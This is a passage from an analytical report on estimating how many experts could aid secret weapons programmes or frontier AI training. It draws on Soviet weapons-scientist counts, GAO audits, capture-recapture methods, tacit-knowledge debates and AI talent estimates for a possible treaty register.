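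Governments can also change the distribution by recruiting. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) list a skilled workforce, electricity, water and chips among the limits on a nation's AI capability. They note that a country can train skilled workers at home, which is slow and expensive, or recruit them from abroad. Because the totals are so small, a few hires would matter. A state that attracted 24 experienced leaders would have as many as France and Saudi Arabia combined on the middle assumptions, and enough for the larger of Zuckerberg's two teams.

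Epoch's list includes only publicly disclosed models, so any estimate based on it would miss the leaders of a secret military project. Unless a government had also trained the staff of a large secret project in secret, most of them would probably have come from the developers on the list, and their former colleagues might notice that they had left.

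## How are these estimates made, and how far off can they be?

The figure of about 200 AI leaders depends on a guess about team sizes, and the figure of 9,000 Biopreparat scientists and engineers depends on one former official's memory. Other estimates start from payrolls, assumed percentages, surveys or lists of authors. Each method has its own typical errors, some of which predictably make the estimate too high or too low.

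### One person's judgement

Most of the weapons figures, and many of the AI ones, are the judgement of someone in a position to know, such as Gates, Alibek, Mirzayanov, Rao or Luan. This method needs no data except the person's memory, so it is often the only one available when records are secret.

An insider's estimate can be too high or too low. He knows his own part of an organisation well and the rest by hearsay, so Alibek's figure for Biopreparat deserves more trust than his figure for the army's institutes. His count may also be too low because he does not know about people who do similar work elsewhere. An outsider looking at a whole programme can see roughly how many people it employs but not which of them matter.

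The wording of the question can also affect the answer. Rao agreed to an interviewer's figure of under 1,000, and he would presumably have agreed to under 2,000 as well.

The top of Gates's range for weapon designers was twice the bottom, while the top of the science centres' range for senior scientists was two and a half times the bottom. Gates's range may be narrower because he knew more or because he thought less about how wrong he could be, so a narrow range is not a sign of better knowledge.

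The best way to check an estimate is to split the total into parts that somebody else can confirm. Mirzayanov broke his 6,000 down by branch, and separate interviews in Moscow produced the same number for the largest branch. Nobody can check Gates's figure of nearly a million this way, because there is no published breakdown.

### Staff rosters

A roster is a list of names from a personnel office or payroll. It is usually a reliable count of the people an organisation paid, but a much less reliable guide to what they knew.

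GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) checked a programme's reported headcount against its payment records. Since 1994 the US Department of Energy had topped up the salaries of former Soviet weapons scientists through its Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention programme. By April 2007 the department said it had supported more than 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians. The auditors obtained complete payment records for 97 projects with 6,453 participants, of whom 3,472, or 54 per cent, had never claimed to have any weapons experience. Of the 6,453 participants, 972 were born in 1970 or later, so they were 21 at most when the Soviet Union collapsed.

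If the same proportion held across the whole programme, only about 7,700 of the 16,770 would have claimed weapons experience. It may not hold, because the auditors chose projects by judgement and could use only those with good records.

Participants' claims about their experience are also doubtful. They declared it themselves, then the director of their institute certified it, and then the ministry above the institute certified it too. The Russian government refused to hand over scientists' CVs. Three officials at American national laboratories told GAO that Russian law forbade them even to ask about people's backgrounds, so they relied on personal knowledge and anecdotes.

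The department said every project went through at least eight stages of review. But senior staff at five of the laboratories said they had neither the time nor the means to check credentials and thought this was mainly the department's job. One of the organisations that paid the scientists had never independently checked anyone's weapons background and didn't think its contract required it to.

The names also changed after the reviews. A project to look for useful compounds in Russia proposed 27 people and eventually paid 152. The department reviewed 18 people for a project to develop straw-fired boilers in Ukraine. That project paid 24 people, only five of whom had been on the original list.

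A list of self-declared experts is likely to be too long when claiming expertise brings in money, and too short when a government wants to hide a programme. The department's guidance required at least 60 per cent of the people on each project to have Soviet-era weapons experience, which gave institutes a reason to exaggerate. Yet 58 of the 97 projects missed that target even by the participants' own declarations. The headline number was too high mainly because the department counted everyone it paid, and false claims were probably a smaller problem.

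An AI company's own staff list would show people's jobs more accurately, but it would still not identify the critical core. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies also report how performance varies among their researchers, using proxies such as code contributions, salaries and computing budgets. Computing budgets come closest to Luan's test, because they show whom a company trusts with expensive machines. But a budget belongs to whoever runs the team, and the person who keeps a training run working may not have one. Chan and colleagues also warn that it is hard to credit research results to individuals who work in groups.

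### Top-down estimates

A top-down estimate needs only a workforce figure and one or more assumed shares, so anyone can make one quickly. In an invented example, a secret programme employs 30,000 to 50,000 people, 15 to 30 per cent of them do technical work, and 10 to 40 per cent of those technical staff would be hard to replace.

| Step | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Programme workforce | 30,000 | 50,000 |
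| Technical share | 15% | 30% |
| Specialists | 4,500 | 15,000 |
| Critical share of the specialists | 10% | 40% |
| Critical core | 450 | 6,000 |

None of these ranges looks unreasonable, but the highest answer is more than thirteen times the lowest. The extremes are unlikely, since all three assumptions would have to be wrong in the same direction. If every value in each range is equally likely and the three errors are unrelated, nine results in ten fall between about 900 and 4,100, which is still a wide range. But the errors may well be related, because an analyst who defines technical work broadly probably also defines critical staff broadly.

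Better information about the payroll would not narrow the estimate much. If the analyst learned that the workforce was 40,000, the estimate would still range from 600 to 4,800. If he learned instead that exactly a quarter of the specialists were critical, it would range from about 1,100 to 3,750. The share of specialists who are critical matters most, and it is the hardest to measure because it requires judging each person.

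The most explicit published example is Esvelt's 2021 estimate of how many people could make known viruses, which also relies on assumed shares. Top-down estimates are not inherently biased in either direction, but two common mistakes make them too high.

One mistake is to apply a share to the wrong group. In the invented example, someone who took 10 per cent of the whole workforce instead of 10 per cent of the specialists would get 3,000 to 5,000 critical people instead of 450 to 1,500. The other mistake is to use an old workforce figure. The National Academies reported that Russia's institutes had close to a million scientists and engineers in 1991 but only 650,000 to 750,000 by 1994. A 1994 estimate that still started from a million would be a third to a half too high, even if it applied the right share.

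### Surveys

Surveys are bad at counting groups that make up a tiny share of the population. Suppose Russia, with about 150 million people, had 5,000 critical weapons scientists. A random survey of 10,000 Russians would include an average of 0.33 of these scientists. About seven in ten such surveys would find none, and a survey that found one would imply a total of 15,000.

People may also not answer truthfully. *Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited* says surveys seriously undercount groups that are rare, stigmatised or vulnerable. Weapons scientists are not stigmatised in the same way, but they are rare and many have signed secrecy agreements, so a survey would probably undercount them too.

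Public health researchers have estimated the size of groups that ordinary surveys miss by asking people about their acquaintances. If 1,000 respondents each know 300 people, the survey covers 300,000 acquaintances. If ten of those are weapons scientists, that is one in 30,000, which implies 5,000 in a country of 150 million. The method would work badly for the Soviet nuclear programme. Its scientists lived in closed cities and mostly knew each other, and their friends elsewhere may not have known what they did. Both problems would make the estimate too low.

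None of the main estimates of weapons or AI experts comes from a survey. The closest is the report in *Kuranty* that three-quarters of aerospace and nuclear scientists would like to work abroad, but it measured what the scientists wanted, not how many there were. Surveys are more useful for measuring preferences like these, or for finding the missing share in a top-down estimate. For example, an institute's staff could say which colleagues they could not do without, if the institute allowed the survey.

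### Counts of authors and conference attendees

Names on papers and conference programmes are public, so a researcher can count them without asking permission. But the total depends on which names the researcher includes.

In the late 2010s, the Montreal start-up Element AI initially estimated that fewer than 10,000 people in the world had the expertise to create machine learning systems. Journalists and recruiters repeated the number, although its source was unclear. According to IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?*, the company later explained that it had only searched for people active at academic AI conferences in the previous seven years.

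For its second estimate, the company searched LinkedIn for people who had earned a PhD since 2015, mentioned subjects such as deep learning or robotics in their profiles, and had certain programming skills. It found 22,000. When it dropped the condition that the PhD was recent, the total rose to at most 90,000. The Chinese internet company Tencent had meanwhile published a figure of 200,000 to 300,000, which included people who used AI in industry as well as researchers.

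A count of conference attendees, like the draft treaty's 70,000, is far higher than the number of people who could lead a frontier training run. LinkedIn searches depend on what people write about themselves, and Element AI acknowledged that its search favoured Western, English-speaking countries.

The draft treaty's figure of 5,000 technical staff is based on contributor lists, which are better evidence because everyone on them contributed to a frontier model. But they too include many people whom a company could replace. For a secret weapons programme, a count of authors would instead be too low. The Soviet designers could not publish their most important work, so the count would leave out many of the people who mattered most.

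### Capture-recapture

Unrecorded people are hard to count with any of these methods. *Capture-recapture* is a way to estimate how many there are. Ecologists have long used it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later check how many fish in a second catch have marks. The National Academies' *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling* describes later uses in counting homeless people and minorities missed by a census.

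With people, two lists take the place of the two catches. In an invented example, two analysts separately list a country's weapons specialists. One list has 400 names, the other has 300, and 60 names are on both. The first list therefore includes 60 of the 300 people on the second, or 20 per cent. If it also includes 20 per cent of all the specialists in the country, the total is:

400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000

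Together, the two lists contain 640 different people, which leaves about 1,360 of the estimated 2,000 specialists on neither. Chance alone could put the estimated total anywhere from about 1,600 to 2,400.

The bigger risk is that the method's assumptions are false. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which develops a more elaborate version for estimating deaths in Gaza, gives four assumptions for the classic two-list method: nobody joins or leaves the population between the lists; everyone has the same chance of being on a given list, and that chance is not close to zero; being on one list does not affect the chance of being on the other; and the names are matched without mistakes.

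Weapons specialists would probably break all four. The most predictable problem is that some people are much better known than others. Suppose there are really 4,000 specialists, and 400 of them are well known because they run laboratories or travel abroad. The same two lists could then come about like this:

| Group | People | On the first list | On the second list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
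| Well known | 400 | 160 | 120 | 48 |
| Everyone else | 3,600 | 240 | 180 | 12 |
| Total | 4,000 | 400 | 300 | 60 |

The analysts would see only the bottom row and would calculate 2,000, half the true number. If everyone had been equally likely to appear on the lists, the overlap would have been about 30 and the method would have given the correct answer, 4,000. Well-known people appear on both lists so often that the lists look more complete than they are.

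The analysts could correct this by estimating each group separately if they knew who was well known. The method gives 400 well-known people (160 × 120 / 48) and 3,600 others (240 × 180 / 12), or 4,000 in total. But they would have to divide the names correctly, and a real population doesn't fall neatly into two groups.

The estimate will instead be too high if being on one list makes someone less likely to be on the other. A list from open scientific meetings and one from closed laboratories, for example, might share so few names that the estimate would be far too high. Matching mistakes also affect the estimate. Russian names have several English spellings, and if the analysts missed 15 of the 60 matches, their estimate would rise from 2,000 to about 2,700.

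Studies of people who are hard to count have had to deal with these problems. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* estimated how many Americans died in encounters with the police in 2015 by comparing official death records with a list that drew on news reports. The researchers could not match 95 of the 1,086 deaths on that list to official records, so they assumed that the official count of such deaths included 43 of them, the same proportion as for the matched deaths.

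*Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* describes a 2019 study that contacted people in three rounds, first handing out a distinctive object and then holding two rounds of interviews. Having three rounds let the researchers compare eight statistical models that allowed for different links between the rounds. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three sources, because nobody can assess whether two sources depend on each other without a third.

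Nobody seems to have published a capture-recapture estimate of weapons scientists or AI researchers, though the US government had some of the data needed for one. By 2001 the State Department's programme had employed about 9,700 senior scientists, and by 2007 perhaps 7,700 people with some claim to weapons experience had worked for the Energy Department's programme. The Moscow science centre handled payments for both. If there were 30,000 senior weapons scientists, the two groups should have had about 2,500 names in common, and if there were 75,000, only about 1,000. Comparing the names in the payment records might have narrowed the range that officials kept quoting.

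The answer would probably have been too low. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* notes that people who have enrolled in one welfare scheme are more likely to enrol in the next, and a scientist who had already received one American grant presumably knew how to get another. The two programmes also defined weapons experience differently. According to GAO, four Russian military biological institutes had never sent the Moscow centre a proposal. Their scientists had almost no chance of being on either list, so the result would best be read as a minimum.

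### How one estimate comes to look like several

The range of 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists is an estimate that has come to be treated as fact. In 2001 GAO attributed it to officials at the science centres and warned that "precise figures are not available".

In 2003 GAO stated that the Soviet collapse had left 30,000 to 75,000 senior scientists "without full-time employment", whereas its 2001 report had said only that many of them lost pay and state-funded work. The 2003 passage also mentioned neither the officials nor the warning. An abstract of the 2001 report in the US Justice Department's online library omits the word "senior" and says that between 30,000 and 75,000 scientists worked on the weapons, although GAO had deliberately left out thousands of junior ones.

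All three documents use a single estimate from people who worked at the science centres, and nobody has published how they made it. The documents' agreement is therefore not independent confirmation. Several of the other figures also come from a single source. Alibek is probably the source of all the totals for the biological programme, and the draft AI treaty's "hundreds" of critical people came from Luan.

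Five independent estimates are more reliable than one because some will be too high and others too low, but copies of a single estimate all share its error. The clearest sign of copying is an exact match. Two people who separately estimated something as vague as the number of senior weapons scientists would be unlikely to arrive at the same two figures, 30,000 and 75,000. An expert who repeats a number presumably doesn't find it absurd, so repetition is some evidence, but much weaker than a second independent estimate.

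Governments can also keep using outdated estimates. In 2007 the Energy Department still based its targets on a 1991 assessment of how many weapons scientists there were, although more recent estimates existed. Its officials admitted to GAO that these targets were not good enough to judge whether the programme was reducing the risk.

### Who gains from a high or low number

Officials who want money have a reason to give high numbers, and the best evidence that this affected published figures comes from the Energy Department's programme. The department said it had helped to create 350 jobs at one Russian institute, but officials there told auditors that only 160 people had been employed, most of them part-time. The department had accepted the job figures in good faith from American companies and foreign institutes. Some of the institutes had a clear interest in keeping the programme going,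 and officials at ten of them said its money helped them attract and keep younger scientists. The auditors did not show that anyone had inflated the figures on purpose.

There is evidence that Russian officials in the early 1990s had a financial motive to exaggerate, but not that it affected their estimates of the number of experts. The Office of Technology Assessment collected several warnings that came with complaints about money. In July 1993 a trade union official at the Chelyabinsk laboratory said that work connected with arms control treaties would have to stop if conditions didn't improve. In 1994 an official of the atomic ministry said that Russia's plutonium stores were unsafe and blamed delays in American aid. The office remarked that his comments might be self-serving. Neither official estimated the number of experts. Mikhailov gave high numbers and also wanted control of the American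 money, but it is a guess that this motive raised his numbers.

It is often harder than it looks to tell whether an estimator would gain from a high or a low number. Officials at the science centres would gain from a high estimate when asking for a bigger budget, but from a low one when showing what share of the scientists they had reached. Cochran and Paine, who were proposing a jobs programme, used an estimate of 7,000 people, which made the programme look cheap.

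In AI, the people who give low estimates often sell or buy scarce skills. IndustryWeek pointed out that Element AI's services would look more attractive if customers believed they could not hire experts themselves. Element AI's chief executive, Jean-François Gagné, replied that he wanted governments and universities to train more people, and that the shortage was slowing his own company's growth. The company later published much higher estimates and explained how it had made them, which one would not expect if it only wanted to make experts look rare.

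Executives' motives are harder to guess. A company that pays a researcher $20 million can justify this to shareholders more easily if only 150 people could do the job. But it could also pay less if its researchers believed that thousands of others could replace them. It is unclear from their interviews whether Luan or Rao had either consideration in mind. Altman's motive is also unclear, though his high estimate suited a company that was losing staff.

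Knowing a source's motive helps in deciding which numbers to check first, but not how far to adjust them. Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve somewhat more weight. In the 2000s a senior official of the Russian atomic agency told GAO that the Energy Department's programme was no longer relevant, because Russia's economy was strong and its scientists were no longer a risk. Russian institutes were still receiving money from the programme, so he was arguing against their financial interest, although national pride may have influenced him.

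### What to ask of a number

If a newspaper reports that "up to 5,000 experts" could help a hostile state build a weapon, the most useful question is what those people can do that someone just outside the count cannot. If they differ only in having a doctorate or having once worked at a certain institute, the number who could really help may be far smaller.

The reliability of a figure also depends on who produced it, in what year, and whether that person could see the whole group or only part of it. If an article cites several sources, it helps to check whether they lead back to different estimates or to the same interview. If the figure was calculated, halving and doubling the least certain assumption shows how much the result depends on it. A figure such as "up to 5,000" also needs a lower limit, because without one the true number could be 4,000 or 400.

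## Who should count as an expert?

In January 1992 Robert Gates counted people with the skill to design a nuclear weapon. Ten months later the British figure in Hansard covered scientists with access to the most sensitive information. The two groups probably overlapped a great deal, but some people with the skill lack the access, and vice versa.

### Ability or access

Access is much easier to count, because states keep records of who may see their secrets. A ministry could in principle take the number from its own files. But these records don't measure ability. An archivist with full clearance may be unable to design a weapon, while a designer who retired in 1985 has lost his clearance but kept most of his skill.

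Vyacheslav Danilenko is hard to classify under either kind of count. He worked for three decades, until 1989, at a leading Soviet nuclear weapons design institute. In November 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reported that an outside expert had given Iran important technical help, and other sources identified the expert as Danilenko. Sharon Weiner of American University reports in *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (The Diplomat, 2011) that he denied helping Iran's nuclear programme and said his work at the institute had no connection with nuclear weapons.

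The man accused of helping Iran had left his institute at least two years before Gates and Hamilton gave their figures, so if the accusation is true, a count of people with current access would have missed him. A count based on employment would have wrongly included him if his denial is true, because he would have worked at a weapons institute for thirty years without becoming a weapons expert.

The American aid programmes of the 1990s had this problem on a much larger scale. Russia was reluctant to hand over a list of its weapons scientists, so US officials took shortcuts. They relied on scientists' own declarations, usually made on a checklist of weapons skills, and sometimes accepted anyone who worked at an institute with a weapons role and was old enough to have worked in Soviet times. One programme treated anybody with an advanced degree in biology as a potential biological weapons scientist,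 and another paid for jobs and community projects for anyone living in a closed nuclear city.

Weiner estimates that at least half of the programmes' resources went to people with no relevant skills. She doesn't show a calculation, and she may have relied partly on GAO's 2007 audit of the payment records. The programmes also ignored experts who had left their institutes, so Danilenko would not have been eligible for help.

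Counting experts by ability requires a standard, and American weapon designers seem to have set theirs far higher than Gates did. In *Knowing Machines*, the Edinburgh sociologist Donald MacKenzie reports interviews with designers at the two US laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore. One thought the country had about fifty "good designers" in the late 1980s and had never had more than eighty. Another put the late-1980s total at about seventy.

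Gates's estimate of one to two thousand Soviet designers is 12 to 40 times the first man's figures, although the Soviet Union, like the United States, had two main design laboratories. The Soviet laboratories may have employed more designers, but probably not that many more. MacKenzie's interviewees counted only people whose judgement their colleagues relied on, and said that a new designer with the right scientific background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Gates probably included junior designers and people who could do only part of the calculations.

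The right standard depends on the purpose of the count. A government that wants to know who can improve an advanced warhead should count the fifty. But a foreign state trying to build its first crude bomb might gain a great deal from someone the Americans would have called a trainee.

### One person or a team

The men who planned the first atomic bomb thought a few people could do most of the scientific work. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos, wrote that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later its technical staff numbered around 3,000, nearly eighty times the planned number of physicists and assistants.

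MacKenzie attributes much of this growth to practical tasks the physicists had expected to be simple. The laboratory needed some skills that nobody would have thought to count. For example, it hired an entomologist and several other biologists because they were good at handling very small samples. A list of America's best nuclear physicists in 1942 would have included most of the famous names at Los Alamos but hardly any of the people who did the engineering.

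The Soviet Union went through something similar a few years later. Yuli Khariton, who led the design of its first bomb, listed 70 people he wanted for the new laboratory at Arzamas-16. He was asked to explain why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number.

In 1964 Livermore tested how few people could do the design work alone. It asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, to design a nuclear weapon using only published sources. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment because American analysts were worried about which country would get the bomb next. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. Dobson and Selden finished in the spring of 1967, after about three person-years of work, with a design that they considered credible without a test. The National Security Archive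 (2025), a research group at George Washington University, has published the surviving records.

Historians disagree about how much this proved. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment*, pointed out that censors blacked out the passages that would show whether the design worked. In what remains, Livermore's reviewers wrote that their own calculations disagreed with two of the team's figures and that the team's confidence in the size of the explosion seemed unwarranted. The best evidence of success was Dobson's memory, decades later, that James Frank, a senior Livermore designer, had privately told him the explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein suspected that it would have been no more than a few kilotons, if anything, but called this a hunch.

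The newer records slightly support the other side. Frank told officials at briefings in the late 1960s that the experiment had been a success, and a State Department notice described the design as workable. But Frank had helped run the experiment, the State Department was presumably repeating what the Livermore staff had told it, and nobody ever built the device.

At one briefing somebody asked whether any three physicists could have done the same. Frank thought not, because Livermore hired selectively and all three men were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. If the country had 12,000 physicists with doctorates (an invented figure), the top quarter would still be 3,000 people, more than Gates's estimate of the number of Soviet designers. But Frank did not claim that everyone in the top quarter could have done it, and one team of three is too small a sample to tell.

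The experiment also left out nearly all the work of making a bomb. The project's papers assumed a set of factories producing five to ten weapons a year, and estimated that the plutonium works would employ several hundred people. So the minimum team for a nuclear weapon could be three people if they only have to design it, or several hundred if they also have to make the material. The thousands at Los Alamos had to do work that nobody had done before, some of which a later programme could avoid.

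Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had money, and the country was one of the most successful at buying what it needed from abroad, but its staff took time to learn to use the equipment, according to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a 1995 newspaper article by Mackenzie and Spinardi. When Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, it had still not solved all the problems of producing the material for a bomb or designing the weapon.

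Western intelligence agencies had also misjudged the skills of the Iraqi team. Dennis suggests in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, that the agencies expected the Iraqis to start from where other countries had got to, but the Iraqis were enriching uranium by a method the Americans had used in the 1940s. A count of Iraqi physicists and engineers would not have revealed this, because two countries with the same number of qualified people can be years apart in their progress.

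Aum Shinrikyo is a more extreme example. Its sarin killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, but its biological programme, with the same leaders and access to the same money, achieved nothing comparable. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that the success of a biological programme depends on how managers organise the work and whether members can share what they learn, as well as on who the members are. She finds the same obstacles in Aum Shinrikyo's and South Africa's biological programmes as in much larger ones. If she is right, a list of a group's experts can show only that the group might succeed.

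### Skill that people can't write down

The main reason to think that few people are really experts is tacit knowledge, which mostly passes between people who work side by side. A new programme without experienced staff therefore has to rediscover it.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear design depends on such skill. Part of their evidence is what designers told them. By the 1980s the laboratories simulated explosions with programs of up to a million lines, yet designers thought a prediction "pretty good" if the real explosion came within 25 per cent of it. They had to know from experience which parts of a simulation to trust. One designer tried to write a secret textbook explaining all this, but gave up.

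Designers also relied partly on each other's judgement. Younger designers took their results to senior colleagues who had been through nuclear tests, and no design went into production without intensive review. Designers had to judge whether small scratches on finished components mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore handled 150 to 200 such questions a month for each type of weapon, because discarding or fully testing every scratched part would have cost too much. Production workers had unwritten skills of their own, so a count of designers alone would leave out people the designers needed.

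There is also historical evidence that written knowledge is not enough to build a bomb quickly. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but Soviet scientists still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. When the United States set up a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its cleared staff could read everything that Los Alamos had written down. The laboratory began with a core of about forty people, few of whom had designed a weapon. Its first two tests failed in 1953, and it had no successful test until 1955.

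There are good replies to each of these points, and MacKenzie raises several himself. The Soviet Union had to build a whole nuclear industry in a country ruined by war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. Livermore deliberately tried new designs instead of copying Los Alamos, so its failures may reflect ambition more than inexperience. The hardest fact for the argument to explain is that the first tests of all the later nuclear powers seem to have succeeded, although most of those countries had little contact with anyone who had designed a bomb before. MacKenzie accepts that this counts against a strong version of the argument.

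Some of the designers also had a motive to say that nobody else could do the work, because they gave their views while resisting a ban on nuclear testing that threatened their jobs. The designers had spent their careers on compact, efficient warheads, where small errors can ruin the result. MacKenzie concedes that errors matter less in larger, simpler weapons. He and Spinardi accepted in their newspaper article that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

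Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail at first, but rarely stops it. That seems about right. An estimate of fifty designers is therefore a poor guide to how many people could help a country get its first bomb, though a better one to how many could maintain an advanced arsenal.

The argument that tacit knowledge matters for biological weapons is a reply to what Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, calls the "standard narrative". In this view, a great many people could make a weapon because scientific advances have made once-difficult laboratory work simple and dangerous organisms are easy to find in nature. In 2008 an American commission on weapons of mass destruction predicted an attack by 2013, most likely with a biological weapon. No such biological attack came, though this might only mean that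 few people wanted to carry one out.

Ouagrham-Gormley takes the opposite view in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), the book-length version of her argument. She finds that developing biological weapons is slow, difficult and expensive, and that programmes rarely achieve what their sponsors expect, however much they spend. Her evidence includes interviews with people who worked in the Soviet and American programmes, which reviewers in ISSF's *Roundtable 9 3* found particularly valuable. She also argues that secrecy makes the work harder, because a hidden programme has to keep its people apart and they then can't learn from one another.

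Published figures rest on opposite assumptions about this. Kevin Esvelt's estimate of 30,000 people assumes that someone with a relevant doctorate and good instructions could produce a virus alone. Anyone who accepts Ouagrham-Gormley's argument would count only people who have done closely related work, preferably in a team that succeeded, and get a much smaller number.

The best argument on Esvelt's side is that tacit knowledge does not always stay tacit. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that is now routine in biology. At first a laboratory could make it work only if it had a technician with "golden hands". Then manufacturers built the skill into a machine, which laboratories now buy and train people to use. An accurate early estimate of how many people could do PCR would have been far too low a decade or two later.

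Not every skill gets automated, however. Nuclear designers had the fastest computers and decades of effort behind their programs, and they still said they needed experienced people. Ouagrham-Gormley's history also covers programmes that had to produce weapons in quantity, whereas Esvelt is worried about one person and one virus. Her point about secrecy applies less to someone working alone, who has no colleagues to hide the work from. But that person also has nobody to learn from, and it is hard to say which effect is bigger without a practical test, which neither Ouagrham-Gormley nor Esvelt has.

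### People who did not know what they were working on

Some Soviet weapons scientists did not know that they were working on weapons. Recruiters approached the best graduates of medical and scientific schools with talk of high-level research and a place at a leading university. Two of the people Smithson interviewed arrived for their first day not knowing they would work with dangerous organisms, and one was shocked to see the sealed doors of a high-security laboratory.

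The director of a biological institute told her that he had worked for about two years before he realised his research was part of a weapons programme. The authorities later told him briefly what it was for, and the KGB then forbade him to attend scientific conferences abroad.

During those first two years, he belongs in some counts of experts and not in others. He was already acquiring skills that a foreign programme might want, so a count of people with dangerous knowledge should include him. A count of potential whistleblowers should not, because he could not have warned anyone about the programme. He would have appeared on a list of people with access to secrets only after the briefing, when he had perhaps been doing the same work for three years. If he had left before he understood the work's purpose, he could honestly have answered "no" on an American checklist of weapons skills.

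Learning that his work was for weapons may also make a scientist riskier, because he then knows which parts of it a buyer would pay for. The KGB's travel ban suggests that the agency thought so. A scientist who never found out might have the same technical ability but not realize that anyone would pay for it.

This secrecy probably did not last long at most institutes. One of Smithson's sources said that word eventually got out about several of them, and that people could refuse to work there or leave, although their careers suffered. So unwitting scientists may make little difference to the totals for the biological programme, but they matter more for the many institutes that did only a little military work.

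### Which AI researchers count

Most staff at an AI company know they are building a frontier model, so the difficult choice there is what experience to require. A count could cover people who have led a training run, people who could lead one, or people who could improve the methods that everyone uses.

Whether someone has led a training run is the easiest of these to establish, because the company has a record of it. But this test counts only people who had the chance to lead one, and in the case of nuclear weapons a similar count became very small. In 2012 Thomas D'Agostino, who ran the agency responsible for American warheads, said that scientists with weapons-testing experience numbered in the mid- to low teens (Brannen (2012), in *Nuke Expert Pool Shrinking*). The United States had not tested a weapon for twenty years, and few people would conclude that only those scientists could have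 helped to design one.

Most users of these figures want to count the people who could lead a training run, but nobody can observe that ability directly. Livermore could cheaply test whether newcomers could design a nuclear weapon, by paying a few young physicists for three years. An AI company that let a newcomer lead a full-sized run would risk wasting months of computing on thousands of expensive chips, so it will usually choose someone who has done it before, and the newcomer's ability stays unknown. David Luan's figure of under 150 people is his opinion of how many he would trust with such a run, which is probably as close as anyone can get at the moment.

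The leader of an AI training run needs engineers who can keep the chips working, just as the physicists at Los Alamos needed machinists. If 150 people could lead a run but only a handful of companies have the engineers to support them, far fewer than 150 runs could take place at once. A state that hired ten leaders and no infrastructure staff might end up like Iraq, with excellent equipment and nobody who had used it.

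Many more people could improve the methods, because much of that work needs little computing power. Barnett (2025), cited by Scher, found that about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing power than eight high-end chips provide. That is around 10²¹ FLOP in total, or one ten-thousandth of a frontier training run in 2024. Most individuals don't own eight such chips, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of machines that size, so a government could not identify these researchers by looking for their computers.

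Barnett measured how much computing power the innovations needed, not who made them, so the finding doesn't show that half of AI progress comes from outside the big companies. Many of the people responsible may have worked at large companies. Barnett also counted innovations without weighing their importance. Scher cites research by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that several of the most consequential innovations bring different benefits at small and large scale. If most of the gain came from the half that needed more computing power, people with eight chips matter less than the finding suggests.

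The definition of an expert should depend on which threat a government wants to prevent. Scher describes three kinds of people who might break a ban on frontier research: a state running a secret project, an established company, and academics or others with few resources. A state with a secret data centre would need people able to lead a large training run, and a register of a few hundred names might cover them. The academics would need only a good idea and a small cluster. Scher expects them to progress slowly, or through a completely new approach, if they progress at all. A register that included them would need thousands or tens of thousands of names, and most of those people could not train a frontier model and would never try.

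## How quickly do the numbers change?

A register of experts would need continual revision because people retire, change jobs and lose skills they no longer use. In the 1990s the main Soviet chemical and biological weapons institutes lost about half their staff, but far fewer scientists seem to have gone to hostile states than Western governments had feared. In AI, the number of people who can lead a frontier training run is probably growing, and AI systems have begun to do part of the work.

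### Staff cuts in the 1990s

In September 1999 Smithson asked people at seven Soviet-era institutes how many staff they had in 1990 and how many were left.

| Institute | Staff in 1990 | Staff in 1999 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GosNIIOKhT, Moscow | 3,500 | 1,500 | 57% |
| Vector, Siberia | 4,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| Applied Microbiology, Obolensk | 3,000 | 1,200 | 60% |
| Highly Pure Biopreparations, St Petersburg | 500 | 250 | 50% |
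| Immunological Engineering, Lyubuchany | 480 | 120 | 75% |
| Molecular Diagnostics and Therapy, Moscow | 600 | 150 | 75% |
| Bioorganic Chemistry, Moscow | 1,000 | 1,000 | none |
| All seven | 13,080 | 6,220 | 52% |

The Institute of Bioorganic Chemistry, which lost nobody, is also a teaching institute. The St Petersburg institute had apparently shrunk to about 150 people before ISTC grants allowed it to rehire 100 former staff in 1998 and 1999.

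The director of the institute at Obolensk told the National Research Council, for a report published in 1996, that his 1,350 employees were half the 1991 number. If the institute had 3,000 staff in 1990 and 1,200 in 1999, about nine-tenths of the decade's staff losses had happened by 1996. By then, an estimate based on the 1990 payroll would have been more than double the actual number.

Civilian science declined quickly too. Employment at research institutes across the former Soviet Union fell by 40 per cent between 1989 and 1993, according to a Russian statistical centre that the National Research Council cites. The Lebedev Physics Institute shrank from 3,500 employees in 1990 to 2,500.

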